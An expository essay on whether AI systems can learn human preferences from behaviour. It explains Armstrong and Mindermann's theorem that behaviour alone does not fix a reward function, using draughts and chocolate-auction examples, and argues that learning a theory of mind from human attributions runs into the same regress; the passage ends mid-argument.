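# The circularity of learning a human theory of mind from human behaviour

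## Theory of mind and the step from behaviour to goals

A theory of mind is an account of how a person's beliefs, goals and errors together produce behaviour. Someone with such an account can use it to tell what another person wants, thinks or has got wrong. Psychologists use the term for the ability to attribute mental states to others. According to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, the term dates from 1978, when Premack and Woodruff tried to find out whether a chimpanzee had a theory of mind. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want. Its researchers would like algorithms to have a theory of mind because people seldom state their aims in full, so an algorithm must often infer them from behaviour. Whether an algorithm can acquire a theory of mind just by observing people is in dispute. The dispute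 depends on a few definitions, which a board game can illustrate.

A father is playing draughts with his six-year-old daughter. Late in the game he moves a piece to a square where she can jump two of his men. She takes them and wins a few moves later. He may have wanted to win and overlooked the jump, or he may have seen it and offered it to her because he wanted her to win. Most onlookers would quickly conclude that he let her win, because they know things that the board doesn't show: adults rarely miss a jump that a six-year-old can find, children who lose every game stop playing, and parents mind about that. If he made the same move in a club final with a cash prize, the same onlookers would call it a blunder. His own words wouldn't settle the question either, because he would say "Oh no, I didn't see that!" whether he had missed the jump or was only pretending to have missed it.

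*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives terms for describing the two readings. A person's *policy* is what they would do in every possible situation. The father's policy covers every position on the board, whether he is playing his daughter, his brother or the club champion, and whether or not money is at stake. It also covers what he would answer if someone asked him about the move. A *reward function* represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Safe moves score high if he wants to win, and the careless-looking move scores high if he wants his daughter to win. The *planner* p turns a reward function R into a policy π, written p(R) = π. It includes everything about how well or badly he pursues his goals, such as how far ahead he looks, what he forgets and what he wrongly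 believes about the position.

A *decomposition* of a policy is a planner and a reward function that together yield it. The losing player's policy has at least two: a careless planner with a reward for winning, and a careful planner with a reward for losing. In these terms, a theory of mind is knowledge of which planners people have and which reward functions they are likely to have. An observer can use this knowledge to choose between decompositions.

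The last term is *identifiable*, which means fixed uniquely by the data, given unlimited amounts of it. Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Doubling every value in a reward function, or adding ten to each, changes no choice and no ranking. The failure at the draughts board is worse, because different moves are good under the two candidates. Watching the father for longer would not settle the matter by itself. If he never misses a jump against his brother, we can infer that he saw this one only by assuming that his planner stays the same when the opponent changes. The same games also fit an account in which he is sharp with his brother and distracted with his daughter. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without some assumption of this kind about the planner, even the complete policy does not determine the reward function.

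### Prediction and attribution

"Learning a theory of mind" can mean that an algorithm learns to predict what the father will do, or that it learns to identify what he wants and where he makes mistakes. The second task, attribution, is the difficult one. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, similarly distinguish forward models, which predict people's choices, from inverse models, which infer the beliefs and goals behind those choices.

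Predictions of human behaviour improve with more data. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict how often people would choose one gamble over another. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later round with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models did better. When researchers collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network predicted them better than every existing psychological theory, though a mixture of the classic theories did equally well and needed far less data.

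The same approach now runs at a much larger scale. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Each doubling of the data improved the largest model's score by less than the one before (0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats, a unit of predictive accuracy), but the gains had not stopped. Oh and Gobet write that the models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated" and serve to estimate how much of the behaviour can be predicted.

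Prediction also has limits, mostly in unfamiliar situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an AI agent's behaviour in one environment only narrows down what it will do in another, even if the agent is competent and always takes the action it expects to be best. In their example, a medical system has learned exactly how well each treatment works on the patients it has seen. Two internal models of the disease fit all of its behaviour so far, but they would lead it to choose opposite treatments for patients who also take a second drug. Watching the system treat such patients would resolve this kind of uncertainty.

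An observer who can predict a person's behaviour perfectly may still not know the person's goals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated this difficulty by assuming that prediction is solved. The observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the *easy* goal inference problem and thought it was wide open. With such a table for the father, an observer would know that he will leave a piece hanging again next Sunday, but not whether that will be a mistake.

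### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy rationality

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, under a reward function it is given. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell introduced the method for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Typically the algorithm tries out a reward function, works out how someone who maximised it would act, compares the result with the recorded behaviour, and adjusts the reward function until the two match as closely as possible. Economists developed much the same mathematics independently, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to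 estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The method assumes in advance that people act optimally, or nearly so. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for anyone who is still learning, such as a film viewer who samples several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. In the draughts game, assuming perfect play would mean treating every mistake as intended, and so concluding that the father wanted to lose the two men he lost.

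The usual repair is to let people err at random. Noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

Here V(a) is the value of action a under the person's reward function, counting its later consequences, and dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β stands for how rational the person is. At zero the choice is completely random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the one formula can cover many kinds of evidence about what people want, from demonstrations of a task to the moment when someone switches a robot off. With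 only two options, a and b, it reduces to

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(a) − V(b))))

This is also the standard form for training language models on human feedback, where people compare two answers and an algorithm infers a reward from their choices.

Suppose the father can either make a safe move or leave the piece hanging. If he wants to win, the safe move is worth 1 to him and the hanging piece 0. If he wants his daughter to win, the values are reversed. With β = 2, he leaves the piece hanging with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12 per cent, if he wants to win, and 88 per cent if he wants her to win. He is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely to leave it hanging if he wants her to win. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees him do so multiplies the prior odds that he wants her to win by that ratio. Someone who thought the two goals equally likely will now be 88 per cent confident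 that he wanted her to win. Someone who gave that goal a 5 per cent chance, which would be high for a club final, will be only 28 per cent confident.

| β | Confidence that he wanted to lose, starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 8% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

The same move can support a probability anywhere from 5 to 99 per cent, depending on the starting odds and on β, and an observer cannot learn either from the move itself. A longer record of choices is not enough to determine β either, because β appears in the formula only as a multiplier of the difference in value. A person with β = 2 and a difference of 1 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and a difference of 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning a case in which the experimenter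 already knows what the person wants.

Many human mistakes are also systematic, which random error models badly. Suppose the father wants to win, but has a blind spot for one kind of jump and falls for it in five games running. Under noisy rationality with β = 2, each lapse counts as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds that he is trying to lose by 7.4. An observer who started at 5 per cent would end up with odds of more than a thousand to one. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to reduce the problem in the training of language models by lowering β for human judgements that probably reflect a cognitive bias. Models trained this way preferred biased answers less often. But the method needs a way to identify biased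 judgements. Horter and colleagues used another language model for this and corrected its verdicts with 20 labelled examples for each type of bias, so the information about which choices were errors came from outside the choices themselves.

### Why goals and not imitation

Imitation would avoid all of this. A program that copies the father needs only his policy, which it can learn by ordinary prediction, but it will also copy his mistakes. Christiano writes that an accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To go farther, a program needs a model of the person's mistakes so that it can work out which parts of the behaviour to drop. The two decompositions of the father's behaviour agree on every move he will ever make, but they call for opposite help. A draughts coach should point out the jump before he moves if he wants to win, but should keep quiet, or perhaps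 suggest a less obvious way to lose, if he wants his daughter to win.

The other reason is that goals carry over to situations where there is no behaviour yet to imitate. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them when explaining how a self-driving car might learn from human drivers. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone provides almost no evidence of what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how people would buy and trade cars under other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better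 off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Imitating Danish drivers could not have shown that most citizens would be better off, because that claim depends on the estimated preferences, and so on the assumption that people chose their cars rationally.

An algorithm needs a theory of mind to infer people's goals from their behaviour. The natural way to learn one is from people, who constantly interpret one another and show their interpretations in what they say and do. But this is also behaviour, so the algorithm would already need a theory of mind to interpret it.

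## Why behaviour alone does not determine goals

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows everything that watching a person could reveal, namely how the world responds to each action and the person's complete policy π. The observer still has to find the planner p and the reward function R behind that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair (p, R) compatible if p(R) = π.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π and reward function R, we can define a planner p that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with π. This is the whole proof of the paper's first theorem, and the paper calls it trivial. Compatibility also excludes few planners, since a planner is compatible with π as long as some reward function makes it produce π. The proof treats a policy as a rule that picks one action in each state, but a state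 can include everything that has happened so far, so the result also covers people who remember, learn and change their minds.

### Five accounts of the same two moves

Suppose the father from the draughts games faces only two situations, a home game against his daughter and the club final. In each he can guard his piece or leave it hanging, and he leaves it hanging both times. The sensible account is that he wanted his daughter to win at home, wanted to win the final himself, and overlooked the jump in the final. This account can be written as a pair (ṗ, Ṙ), where the reward function Ṙ represents what he wants and the planner ṗ turns those wants into moves. At home, ṗ picks the move that better serves what he wants. In the final, it leaves the piece hanging whatever he wants.

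Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate decompositions that fit any policy. The *indifferent* planner p_π returns π for every reward function, so it can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere, which means the father wants nothing and simply acts this way. The *greedy* planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It is paired with R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the father does and 0 to anything else, so he wants to make exactly the moves he makes. The *anti-greedy* planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and is paired with −R_π, so the father always makes the move he most dislikes.

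Another pair comes from negating both parts of the sensible account. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function R as p would treat −R, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The negated pair then produces the same policy, since −ṗ(−Ṙ) = ṗ(Ṙ) = π. On this account, the father wants to win against his daughter but reliably picks the losing move, and he wants to lose the final and loses it by accident.

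| Account | Reward at home (hang, guard) | Reward in the final (hang, guard) | Best policy under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible: (ṗ, Ṙ) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Hang at home, guard in the final |
| Indifferent: (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Any |
| Greedy: (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Hang in both |
| Anti-greedy: (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Guard in both |
| Sign-flipped: (−ṗ, −Ṙ) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Guard at home, hang in the final |

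This small world has only four policies, and each is the best one under some row of the table. So even a helper who knows everything the father will ever do has no reason yet to prefer one piece of advice over another.

A Bayesian observer would weigh the rows by probability, but needs one more ingredient to do so. The probability of the policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

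and this has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probabilities of the planners. Treating all planners as equally likely does not help. Suppose a reward function records only which move is better in each situation, which leaves four possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of them, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For every reward function, exactly 64 of the 256 produce the father's policy. All four reward functions get the same likelihood, one quarter, and the observer ends with the odds it started with. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, with the reward function in the place of the "ought".

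### Milder ambiguities

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt two categories of ambiguity from Amin and Singh (2016). One of these, *representational* ambiguity, is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which policy is optimal. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling travel, adds the case of potential-based shaping, in which extra rewards for reaching certain positions can leave the optimal policy unchanged if later steps take them back. The review also notes that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. In draughts, a bonus for every move would give a player a reason to prolong the game.

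*Experimental* ambiguity arises when the observer has seen too few environments. In the club final, whoever wins the game also wins the cash, so the observer can't tell from the father's play there which of them he is after. Watching him in a match without a prize might help. Observing optimal play in a wide enough class of environments resolves experimental ambiguity, but it cannot resolve the ambiguity in the table, because the policy π already covers every environment the father could be in.

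Methods that recover a unique reward function rely on information beyond the observed behaviour. For example, Rawat and Rust cite a condition found by van der Laan and colleagues (2026), which requires the observer to know in advance a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Work on learning from people who act imperfectly also relies on assumptions about their imperfections. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that research on flawed demonstrators usually treats the flaws as temporary exploration that disappears with more data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that earlier attempts to learn people's suboptimality assume a policy that stays fixed over time. They drop that assumption for people who are still learning, but need a weaker one about how such people learn.

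### What a wrong choice could cost

The loss from acting on the wrong reward function has a measure called regret. If V*(R) is the best total reward that any policy could be expected to collect under R, and V(π, R) is what the policy π can be expected to collect, then

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

A helper who does not know R might look for a cautious policy with low regret under every candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem of Everitt and colleagues (2017) that limits what caution can achieve. For any policy π,

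max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret, because whatever it collects under a reward function R, it loses under −R. Its regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst results under R. If R is the reward function with the widest gap, at least one of the two regrets must be at least half that gap. With a single choice between two moves and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2. A helper who tosses a coin risks a regret of 1, and no other rule can guarantee less.

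Everitt and colleagues proved their theorem for an agent that sees a corrupted version of its reward. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper thought the result carried over with little work, because an unknown planner distorts a reward function just as an unknown fault in the reward signal does. The reviewer recommended emphasising the argument about simplicity more and the bound less. That seems right, because no-free-lunch theorems like this one hold in every field where an observer assumes nothing, and a preference for simple hypotheses usually gets around them.

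### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether Occam's razor would rule out the degenerate accounts of the father, which look contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object, and find that short programs can describe these accounts.

Appending a few instructions to the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R) produces a program for the indifferent pair that is only slightly longer. The added instructions apply the planner p to the reward function R to get π, wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero. Different instructions produce the greedy pair by building the reward function that gives a reward of 1 for whatever π does and attaching a short loop that searches for the highest reward. Adding two minus signs turns the greedy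 pair into the anti-greedy pair, or (p, R) into (−p, −R).

All these constructions use six basic operations:

- attaching a zero reward to a planner
- attaching the greedy planner to a reward function
- applying a planner to a reward function
- negating both members of a pair
- turning a policy into its indifferent planner
- turning a policy π into the reward function R_π

A programming language is *c-reasonable* if combining these operations to build the degenerate and sign-flipped pairs adds at most c to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any such language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c longer than the shortest compatible pair, and the lengths of (−p, −R) and (p, R) differ by at most c. Armstrong's 2017 blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* contains an earlier version of the proof. He remarks there that he had at first expected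 complexity to help.

These proofs establish less than the paper's title suggests. Suppose that the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and that c is 200. The degenerate pairs then take at most 1,000,200 bits, which is barely longer. But under the usual simplicity prior every extra bit halves the probability, so a gap of 200 bits would make the shorter pair about 10⁶⁰ times as probable. The result therefore depends on which pair is shortest. If the most compact way to generate the father's behaviour was to compute it from what he wants and where he makes mistakes, the sensible pair would be slightly shorter than the degenerate ones, and Occam's razor would favour it.

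To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that a sensible decomposition is well above the minimum length. They argue for this claim, their Conjecture 9, but do not prove it. They say "sensible" is hard to define formally, since a good definition would come close to solving the whole problem.

### The case for the conjecture

Their argument begins with how much detail a sensible decomposition contains. In a well-known experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted the prices they were willing to pay for goods. This is the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. A sensible decomposition has to specify how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and it has to do the same for every other bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain almost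 none of this detail. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs the father never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair he loses exactly one unit at every step.

This shows that the sensible decomposition is long, but a long description can still be the shortest one available. The variation in people's judgements of rationality is a stronger argument. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which common choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can change what people report about their own values. If competent judges split the same policy into wants and errors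 differently, at least some of them are adding something that is not in the policy, and a program for any particular split has to contain that addition.

Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining evidence is that philosophers and economists have historically looked for a simple rule that leads from behaviour to preferences, without success. That counts for a little, though physicists have not finished looking for simple rules either. I think a better reason, though more an outsider's than a mathematician's, would be that brains do not seem to have separate parts for a reward function and a planner.

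The shortest program for a person's behaviour would probably simulate the whole brain, and a sensible decomposition would then need extra instructions to decide which brain activity counts as wanting. This makes the conjecture plausible, but it has not been proved.

The same construction works in physics. A theory with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists every event is only slightly longer than the best theory, yet scientists still trust Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that preferences differ from physics because the choice between accounts affects what we do. In one imagined rival to general relativity, invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. Einstein's theory is simpler, but an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also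 make identical predictions, but a program will act very differently depending on which one it uses. A reader of the post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One account treats the coffee as a mistake and another treats the abstinence from heroin as a mistake, and both can fit everything the person does.

### Objections to the simplicity argument

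Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. The lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and in a suitably odd language the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in such a language. The language is not c-reasonable for any small c, because it makes the degenerate pairs much longer than the sensible pair they come from. Its designer would also have had to know the sensible pair already, so the choice of language would supply the information that the observer was supposed to find.

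Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that combine program length with running time, because some of the degenerate pairs are short but slow. The greedy planner, for example, has to run the father's policy once for every available move to evaluate R_π. Under these measures, the indifferent pair stays near the minimum because it runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs do too, if the planner can read the reward function's source code, identify the policy inside it and run that policy once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the indifferent solution at home and the greedy one at the club.

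Practical machine learning uses other penalties on complexity, known as regularisation. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's early version, cautioned that the proof does not clearly extend to all of them, though he found it suggestive. A NeurIPS reviewer objected, more practically, that regularised methods perform well even when they miss the true reward function. This is true when the demonstrator is competent and the aim is to match the demonstrator, but it does not help in deciding which of the father's moves to correct. The same reviewer regretted that the paper reports no experiment with people. The theorems do not need one, but evidence about people would bear on the conjecture. The reviewer who questioned the regret bound also objected that the submitted draft assumed a person's biases remain complex even given the policy, by a margin that seemed chosen to make a proof work.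 That reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and the current text presents it as a conjecture.

A prior over whole agents, which some critics would use instead of a prior over pairs, can identify an agent's program without determining what the agent wants. These critics would find the simplest program that behaves like the person and infer the person's goals from it. Armstrong's 2017 post describes an agent whose whole program is known and very short. It presses button 0 until somebody presses a switch, then presses button 1 until somebody presses the switch again. The agent may want button 0 pressed, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want button 1 pressed, in which case the switch releases it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. The program's internal structure might help, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggest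 with two poker programs that make the same call for opposite reasons, but only with further assumptions about what that structure means.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows someone a manipulative advert, records the purchase and concludes that the customer likes the product. The purchase could come from a rational customer whose tastes the advert changed, or from one whose tastes are the same as before and who is now acting against them.

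The same difficulty remains when we add other kinds of evidence, such as people's statements that they would rather be exercising than watching television, or the large psychological literature on human error. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) argued that the theorem still applies to one person's policy combined with all of this text, and even to the policies of every human being together. What people say and write is also behaviour, and one simple account treats all of it as things perfectly rational agents say for effect, as a dishonest politician does in a speech. According to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a superintelligent AI could have all the world's video feeds and social science and still conclude that people are fully rational.

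Armstrong argues that excluding absurd accounts by hand is not enough. One of his readers pointed out that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which should rule out any theory on which he wants the opposite of what he does. Armstrong agreed, but replied that excluding a particular reward function supplies at most one bit of information, and that very many wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one. He estimated that someone who excluded them all would have written the right one by hand. The reader thought that a few general constraints would exclude far more, such as requiring the reward function itself to predict most of what people do. Neither showed how many constraints are needed. Requiring the reward function to predict behaviour also amounts to assuming that people mostly do what is good for them, which is an assumption about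 planners that nobody has confirmed by observation.

### The argument from information

A shorter version of the argument does without programs. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* puts it in words: a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour does. Shannon entropy, written H, makes this exact. It is the average number of bits needed to specify something, given a probability for each possibility. Because the policy follows from the reward function and the planner, specifying π as well as R and p costs nothing extra. The standard rule for splitting up joint entropy then gives

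H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p | π)

The last term is the information about the pair that the observer still lacks after learning the whole policy. It is zero only if each policy has a single possible decomposition. In the father's two-situation world, if the four reward functions are equally likely and so are the 256 planners, the pair contains 2 + 8 = 10 bits. The policy provides 2 bits, so 8 are missing. The policy gives no information about the reward function alone, since all four remain equally likely.

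One commenter doubted the argument, saying that human behaviour already contains a great deal of information. But the equation shows that however large H(π) is, the pair contains all of that information plus the missing term. The size of that term depends entirely on the prior. An observer who is certain that people are nearly rational has few decompositions left to consider, and may lack only a few bits. The equation does not show that the sensible pair needs a longer program than its rivals, because specifying a degenerate pair also takes more information than specifying the policy. It therefore supports the need for outside information but not Conjecture 9.

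### A chocolate auction

A toy model of Armstrong's shows what the missing bits are about. Someone bids for a bar of chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that the best plan is to bid what the bar is worth to them. They value their favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before describing the bar, the auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0. Hearing 60 raises the bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. The auctioneer then calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". The observer records these bids:

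| Number mentioned | Milk ("sweet") | Dark ("sour") |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The bidder's behaviour fits two explanations. The more obvious one is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate and suffers from the anchoring bias. The other is that the bidder has no bias but has an unusual taste for naming prices close to a number they have just heard, and values that pleasure at €10.

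The words may matter as well. Suppose that the bidder really prefers dark chocolate, and that "sweet" adds €10 to any bid while "sour" takes €10 off. Milk chocolate then fetches 30 + 10 = €40 before any anchoring, and dark fetches 40 − 10 = €30, exactly as if the bidder preferred milk. The effect of the words could itself be a bias, or it could be a real difference in enjoyment, much as a placebo can work on someone who knows what it is. That makes six accounts of the same bids:

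| Effect of the number | Effect of the words | Favourite chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | None | Milk |
| Pleasure | None | Milk |
| Bias | Bias | Dark |
| Pleasure | Bias | Dark |
| Bias | Pleasure | Dark |
| Pleasure | Pleasure | Dark |

If all six possibilities are equally likely, choosing among them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain. A friend buying a present would want that information to decide between milk and dark chocolate.

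An experimenter could let the bidder choose the number. A bidder who enjoys matching it might ask for 0, to have the pleasure of bidding low. A biased bidder who knows about anchoring might ask for the true value of the bar, and one who doesn't might pick at random. If the bidder picks at random, though, a theorist can still explain this as a preference by adding a small pleasure in picking numbers at random. To most people this seems contrived. Armstrong explains that they are using background knowledge. They know that people want money, treat one euro like another, and either recognise the effect of anchoring or think that the number is irrelevant. Similarly, replacing "sour" with "full-bodied" would be a good test of the words' effect, but only if the experimenter already knows which words sound attractive. This knowledge is correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't come from the bids.

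### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that nobody can deduce from observation alone. One example is that anchoring is a bias and a liking for chocolate is not. Another is noisy rationality, though they consider this too strong. A bare preference for simplicity is too weak, and they hope that some modest set of assumptions between the two would let an algorithm infer the rest from data.

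The theorem applies to human observers as well as algorithms. Yet people routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgements often agree. Most onlookers at the draughts board would reach the same verdict about the father. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation.

The theorem does not establish how large these assumptions have to be. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that for an AI that already understands human concepts, an instruction to treat a certain collection of psychology research as roughly true could be nearly enough. Armstrong describes a hopeful case in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences allow the AI to use the rest of human writing on the subject, and a pessimistic one in which biases and preferences are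 so entangled that each new situation needs new labels.

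## Why the problem returns when the theory of mind must itself be learned

An algorithm that lacks normative assumptions might be able to learn them from people, if people already share them. Armstrong proposes this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post about a poker game. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want Bob and think she is about to lose to him, which would suit her. Readers had pointed out that we could resolve this doubt by watching how Alice responds when Bob flirts with her, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she sees his cards.

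Armstrong replies that such evidence helps only because we already interpret people's behaviour in a particular way. There could be an agent who does everything a money-loving Alice would do, including the confessions to friends, but who wants Bob. Such an agent would not match our idea of a human being, but no observation would rule it out. However, people's ideas of a human being are very similar. They usually agree, for example, about who is angry, and agree that drink makes people less rational. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He concludes that researchers could extract the necessary assumptions from people, who already use them, instead of deriving them from first principles. They could then deal with the contradictions in human values.

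In the draughts example, the algorithm would watch the onlookers as well as the father. It would use thousands of their verdicts, such as "he let her win" and "he missed it", to learn how people tell a deliberate bad move from a mistake. It could then apply their method to players no onlooker has judged.

### The objection and Armstrong's replies

A commenter on the post asked how anyone could do this without already having an algorithm for learning values, and why the rules people use to infer one another's values should be easier to learn than the values themselves. Armstrong answered that the rules are more useful, because we could use them to learn any person's values, while knowing one person's values doesn't tell us anyone else's. He added that the rules are part of the definition of human values. He thinks people's models of each other's values exist in the world for an algorithm to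 find, but the values themselves do not.

The critic granted that this might save computation but thought the problem was conceptually just as hard. Suppose an onlooker believes that someone has values X, but would conclude after long reflection and with better information that the person has values Y. An algorithm that copies the onlooker's present judgement will arrive at X. To arrive at Y, it needs a model of how the onlooker's reasoning is limited, which is the original problem applied to the onlooker. Armstrong asked what it meant to say that someone "actually" has values Y. The critic offered the judgement after reflection as a rough definition and called values a "pre-formal concept" for now, but would still reject any AI that acted on X merely because someone's current models implied X.

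Armstrong then said he would first find the components of preferences inside the human brain, which he calls proto-preferences, and then combine them in a way that respects people's preferences about their own preferences. The critic replied that proto-preferences are not identifiable either, and that the algorithms people use to infer them are "just as unidentifiable". The critic also asked whether Armstrong still endorsed the claim that we just need to extract the assumptions people are already making. Armstrong answered that the sentence was "somewhat poorly phrased", and agreed that extracting people's normative assumptions is no easier than extracting proto-preferences, but he did not think extracting proto-preferences was an insoluble problem.

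The critic objected that Armstrong's own impossibility result applies unchanged to momentary preferences. Armstrong replied that people often build mental models of a situation and label some of the possibilities in them as better or worse, and he defined a proto-preference as such a model with its labels. To find one, an observer has to go beyond behaviour and look inside the person, and also has to assume that the labels correspond to what the person really wants.

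The critic found this "usefully specific" but raised several doubts. An AI that copied a person's models would also copy the person's mistakes, for example about engineering. If it searched through more options than the person would, it would meet odd cases in which the labels gave bad answers. Someone would also have to decide which models and labels are the person's own, since people also carry models of their friends, with the friends' likes and dislikes attached. The critic expected most neuroscientists to say that their field could not do this work within ten years. Even so, the critic was more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

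In his last reply, Armstrong argued that people's models are less narrow than the critic feared. Someone who thinks "if someone is drowning, I should help them" mostly wants the drowning person to be saved, so an AI could rescue them in ways its owner had never thought of. He admitted he might have been "a bit glib" about neuroscience. For the moment, he hoped his definition would help predict when simpler methods fail, such as when people are asked what they want but have reason to lie. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes his later version of the idea, in which each simple preference, of the form "A is better than B", comes with the model the person was "supposedly" using at the time. The word "supposedly" leaves open the critic's question of whose model it is.

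By the end of the exchange, Armstrong was no longer defending a way to learn from behaviour alone. Another commenter pointed out that an algorithm that learns how people make mistakes needs data. That data will probably be part of what people do, and the theorem already applies to an observer who sees everything people do.

### The regress in five steps

The objection can be set out as an argument with five premises:

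1. An algorithm cannot tell what people want from their behaviour without a theory of mind.
2. If nobody gives the algorithm a theory of mind, it has to learn one from observation.
3. All it can observe of people's theory of mind is their attributions, meaning what they say and do when they interpret one another.
4. Attributions are behaviour, so the algorithm needs a theory of mind to interpret them.
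5. Interpreting attributions is no easier than interpreting other behaviour.

An algorithm with no theory of mind therefore cannot get one by watching people interpret each other. Suppose the aunt says the father let the girl win, and the grandmother says the aunt is only being kind. The grandmother's remark might help the algorithm interpret the aunt's, but it is another attribution, which the algorithm also has no way to interpret.

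The proof from the previous section applies here almost unchanged. Let J be the aunt's complete attributions, meaning everything she would say about any person after seeing any stretch of behaviour. Let M be her theory of mind, which determines what she privately concludes in each case. A reporting rule q turns her conclusions into what she says, so q(M) = J. The rule covers her tact, jokes, lies and slips of the tongue, as well as what she means by her words.

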